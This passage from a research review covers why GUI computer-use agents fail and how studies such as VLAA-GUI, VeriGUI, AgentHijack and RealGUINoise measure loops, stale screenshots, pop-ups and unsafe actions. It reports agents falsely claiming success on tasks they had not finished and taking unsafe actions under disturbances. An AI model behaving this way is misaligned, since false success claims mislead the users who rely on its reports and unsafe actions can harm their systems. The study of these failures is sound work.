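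The studies define loops differently, but the agents also seem to fail in different ways. In VLAA-GUI, most failed attempts ended with the agent falsely claiming success, which means few could have ended in a timeout. An agent that rarely declares success would instead keep clicking until it ran out of steps.

VLAA-GUI runs a loop breaker after every action. If the agent repeats an action and nothing visible changes, it must switch to another method, such as a keyboard shortcut instead of a click. If the same screen appears three times, it must change its overall strategy. A model also reviews the recent steps and can forbid the repeated action.

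This reduced the share of steps that Gemini wasted in loops from 4.9 to 2.8 percent. With a 50-step budget, it raised Gemini's success rate from 58.9 to 63.1 percent on OSWorld and from 52.6 to 60.4 percent on WindowsAgentArena. Claude looped less and gained almost nothing on OSWorld with 100 steps. Han and colleagues also added the completion check, the loop breaker and online search to CoAct-1, whose score rose from 65.1 to 70.3 percent. That test had only 60 tasks, so the gain is about three tasks and could be partly chance.

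Zhang, Xue and colleagues instead train the model to check the effect of each action. Before receiving the next screenshot, their agent, VeriGUI, writes down a prediction of what will happen. It compares the new screen with that prediction to decide whether the action worked. If nothing changed, it has to diagnose the problem and choose a correction.

The training data comes from ordinary phone recordings. To simulate a failed click, the team shows the model the old screenshot again, with the click already in its history. SFT on these examples teaches the basic response, and RL then rewards correct judgments. The model loses 2 points for claiming success when nothing happened, four times the penalty for the opposite mistake.

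One robustness test injects an action that has no effect and measures how often the model's next action is the right correction. The 3-billion-parameter VeriGUI recovered in 51.1 percent of cases and the 7-billion-parameter version in 52.5 percent, compared with 45.5 percent for UI-TARS-7B. UI-TARS-7B repeated the failed action in only 13.4 percent of cases, the lowest rate in the test, so when it failed to recover, it had usually chosen a different wrong action.

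VeriGUI's lead of six or seven points is modest given that it was trained on this exact kind of fault, and it still failed to recover almost half the time. The test also covers only the simplest kind of error. A wrong click often opens a different page, and the agent must then work out where it is before it can go back. UI-TARS's training on corrected mistakes includes cases like that.

### Acting on a screen that has changed

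A correct decision can also fail because the screen changes while the agent is working. Chen and Wang, whose moving balloon appeared earlier, distinguish four ways this happens:

- The agent never receives a screenshot of an important change.
- A newer screenshot is available, but the agent decides from an older one.
- The decision is right when the agent makes it, but the screen changes before the click lands.
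- The click arrives after the chance to act has passed.

An agent's response time alone doesn't show whether it missed a target because it clicked too slowly or because its screenshot was out of date. In two runs, the agent clicked 400 milliseconds after its last screenshot and missed a disappearing notification. In one run, the notification vanished after the agent had decided to click, so a faster click would have helped. In the other, it vanished before the agent decided, so the agent needed a newer screenshot.

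To test whether change itself confuses the model, one study showed an agent the same moving screens under two conditions. The agent understood the screens, succeeding 96 percent of the time when its answer stayed valid until it acted. Its success rate fell to 29 percent when the task continued without waiting for it, because it acted too late.

The controller can update a click's coordinates, as in the balloon test, replace outdated text, or prompt the model to decide again. With an eight-second deadline, a 27-billion-parameter model using this controller succeeded every time, while the same model in Agent S3 never did. These were five small tasks designed around timing, so they don't show how often timing causes failures in everyday work.

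### Losing track of earlier information

Few studies have directly measured how often agents forget something from a dropped screenshot. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) sorted GPT-5.4-mini's failures into four types, without a separate type for forgetting. Forgetting would probably count as a cognitive failure, their broad category for misunderstanding the task or the next step.

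Their study does show that adding more screenshots is a poor substitute for memory. They gave the agent full screenshots from similar past tasks and counted how many OSWorld failures involved each type. One failure can involve several:

| Type of failure | No added memory (%) | Full screenshots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the task or next step | 82.6 | 75.0 |
| Misreading the screen | 73.1 | 69.6 |
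| Missing an operation hidden in a menu or shortcut | 67.1 | 78.8 |
| Clicking in the wrong place | 27.5 | 36.1 |

Screenshots saved from other tasks helped the agent understand its situation but made its actions worse. When Choi and colleagues stored only the part of each screen that mattered for the action, the success rate was a third higher than with full screenshots. Because these memories came from other tasks, the result is only indirect evidence about forgetting within a single task.

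A written record of progress may be more useful than the ability to go back. *BEAP-Agent* keeps a list of subtasks and marks each one as pending or complete. When Lu, Weng and colleagues removed the component that updates this list and decides when to go back, the score fell from 28.2 to 23.6 percent. Losing the ability to go back accounts for 1.9 points of this 4.6-point drop, and losing the list updates probably accounts for most of the remaining 2.7.

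### Pop-ups, other resolutions and reworded instructions

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, added nine common disturbances to the OSWorld tasks. These are the success rates of three UI-TARS models, in percent:

| Disturbance | UI-TARS-7B-DPO | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 22.4 | 24.2 |
| Pop-ups | 13.1 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| Changed resolution | 10.0 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
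| Login check | 8.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| Overlapping windows | 13.9 | 18.9 | 19.3 |
| Accidental click | 14.0 | 14.4 | 22.5 |
| Minimized app | 13.6 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| Lost network connection | 13.3 | 19.8 | 22.0 |
| Subtitles on the screen | 15.6 | 19.3 | 22.8 |
| Marks on the screen | 13.4 | 20.4 | 23.3 |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B was the best of the three on clean screens but the worst with pop-ups, sometimes clicking on one even when the target was fully visible. The original UI-TARS uses normalized coordinates, which should suit any resolution, but both of its versions lost more than a third of their successes when the resolution changed. Converting the coordinates correctly is evidently not enough if the model has trouble recognizing elements at an unfamiliar size.

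Sun and colleagues then trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with reinforcement learning on disturbed screens and added a second model to describe changes and check the starting conditions. Success with pop-ups rose from 10.3 to 21.5 percent, but success with a changed resolution rose only to 12.5 percent. Success with login checks doubled to 20.2 percent, but this is weak evidence that the agent handles logins better, because the second model can report the problem and ask for a fresh start.

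Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested seven agents with 42 kinds of disturbance on websites and phones. Each agent had three tries at a task, of up to ten steps each, and passed if any try succeeded. Even so, the disturbances lowered every agent's success rate, with relative losses from 13.8 to 78.6 percent. Timing problems, such as delays and interruptions, reduced successes by 35.3 percent, while changes in appearance reduced them by 16.0 percent. Two phone agents each completed 14 of 35 tasks on clean screens, but with disturbances one completed nine and the other three.

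Such tests mostly add artificial or temporary disturbances. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) notes that they omit the lasting differences between users' screens caused by each person's settings and history.

Rewording an instruction can make an agent more or less reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to spell out what the grading scripts expect. Pass^3 rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent for GPT-5, from 61.2 to 67.3 percent for Claude and from 35.7 to 38.2 percent for Kimi. Some apparent unreliability therefore comes from vague instructions, which an agent can reasonably interpret differently from one run to the next. An ordinary user's clearer wording might help less, however, because the rewritten instructions used information from the grading scripts.

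Zhang, Liang and colleagues compared giving models a short statement of the goal with giving them step-by-step directions for the same task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 51.5 percent of tasks with directions and 41.4 percent with the short goal. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small specialized model, did worse with directions, completing 10.1 percent of tasks compared with 15.4 percent with the short goal.

### Asking the user and confirming risky actions

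*GUI-Robust* (2025) lists situations in which an agent should involve its user, including login pages, CAPTCHAs and a lost network connection. The original UI-TARS has a CallUser() action for this purpose. But when Sun and colleagues gave UI-TARS-1.5-7B tasks that required a password it didn't have, the model kept trying other actions.

The right answer from a user can make an agent much more reliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model play the user and explain what was wrong after each failed attempt, with up to five retries:

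| Agent | Pass^3, original (%) | Told only that it failed (%) | Told what was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 45.4 | 55.7 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7 | 49.6 | 63.4 |

The agents did not have to decide when to ask, and the simulated user had access to the grading results. A real user would first have to notice the failure, which is hard when the agent claims to have finished.

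Disturbances also make agents less safe. In *RealGUINoise*, the share of attempts without an unsafe action fell from 98.6 to 78.6 percent for Claude Computer Use and from 100 to 54.3 percent for the phone agent AppAgent. Wu and colleagues defined unsafe actions separately for each task and don't report how many involved a missing confirmation.

Many tests leave out the actions that most need the user's confirmation. GraceBench's tasks stop short of payments, orders and changes to account permissions, to avoid causing real harm. The other experiments ran on virtual machines, emulators or copies of websites. None of these tests can show how often an agent on someone's own computer asks before it buys, sends or deletes something.

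Han and colleagues warn that a mistaken action can do this damage before any completion check detects it. For real use, they recommend an isolated environment, limited permissions, a log of every action, a way to undo changes, and confirmation before the agent does anything sensitive or irreversible.
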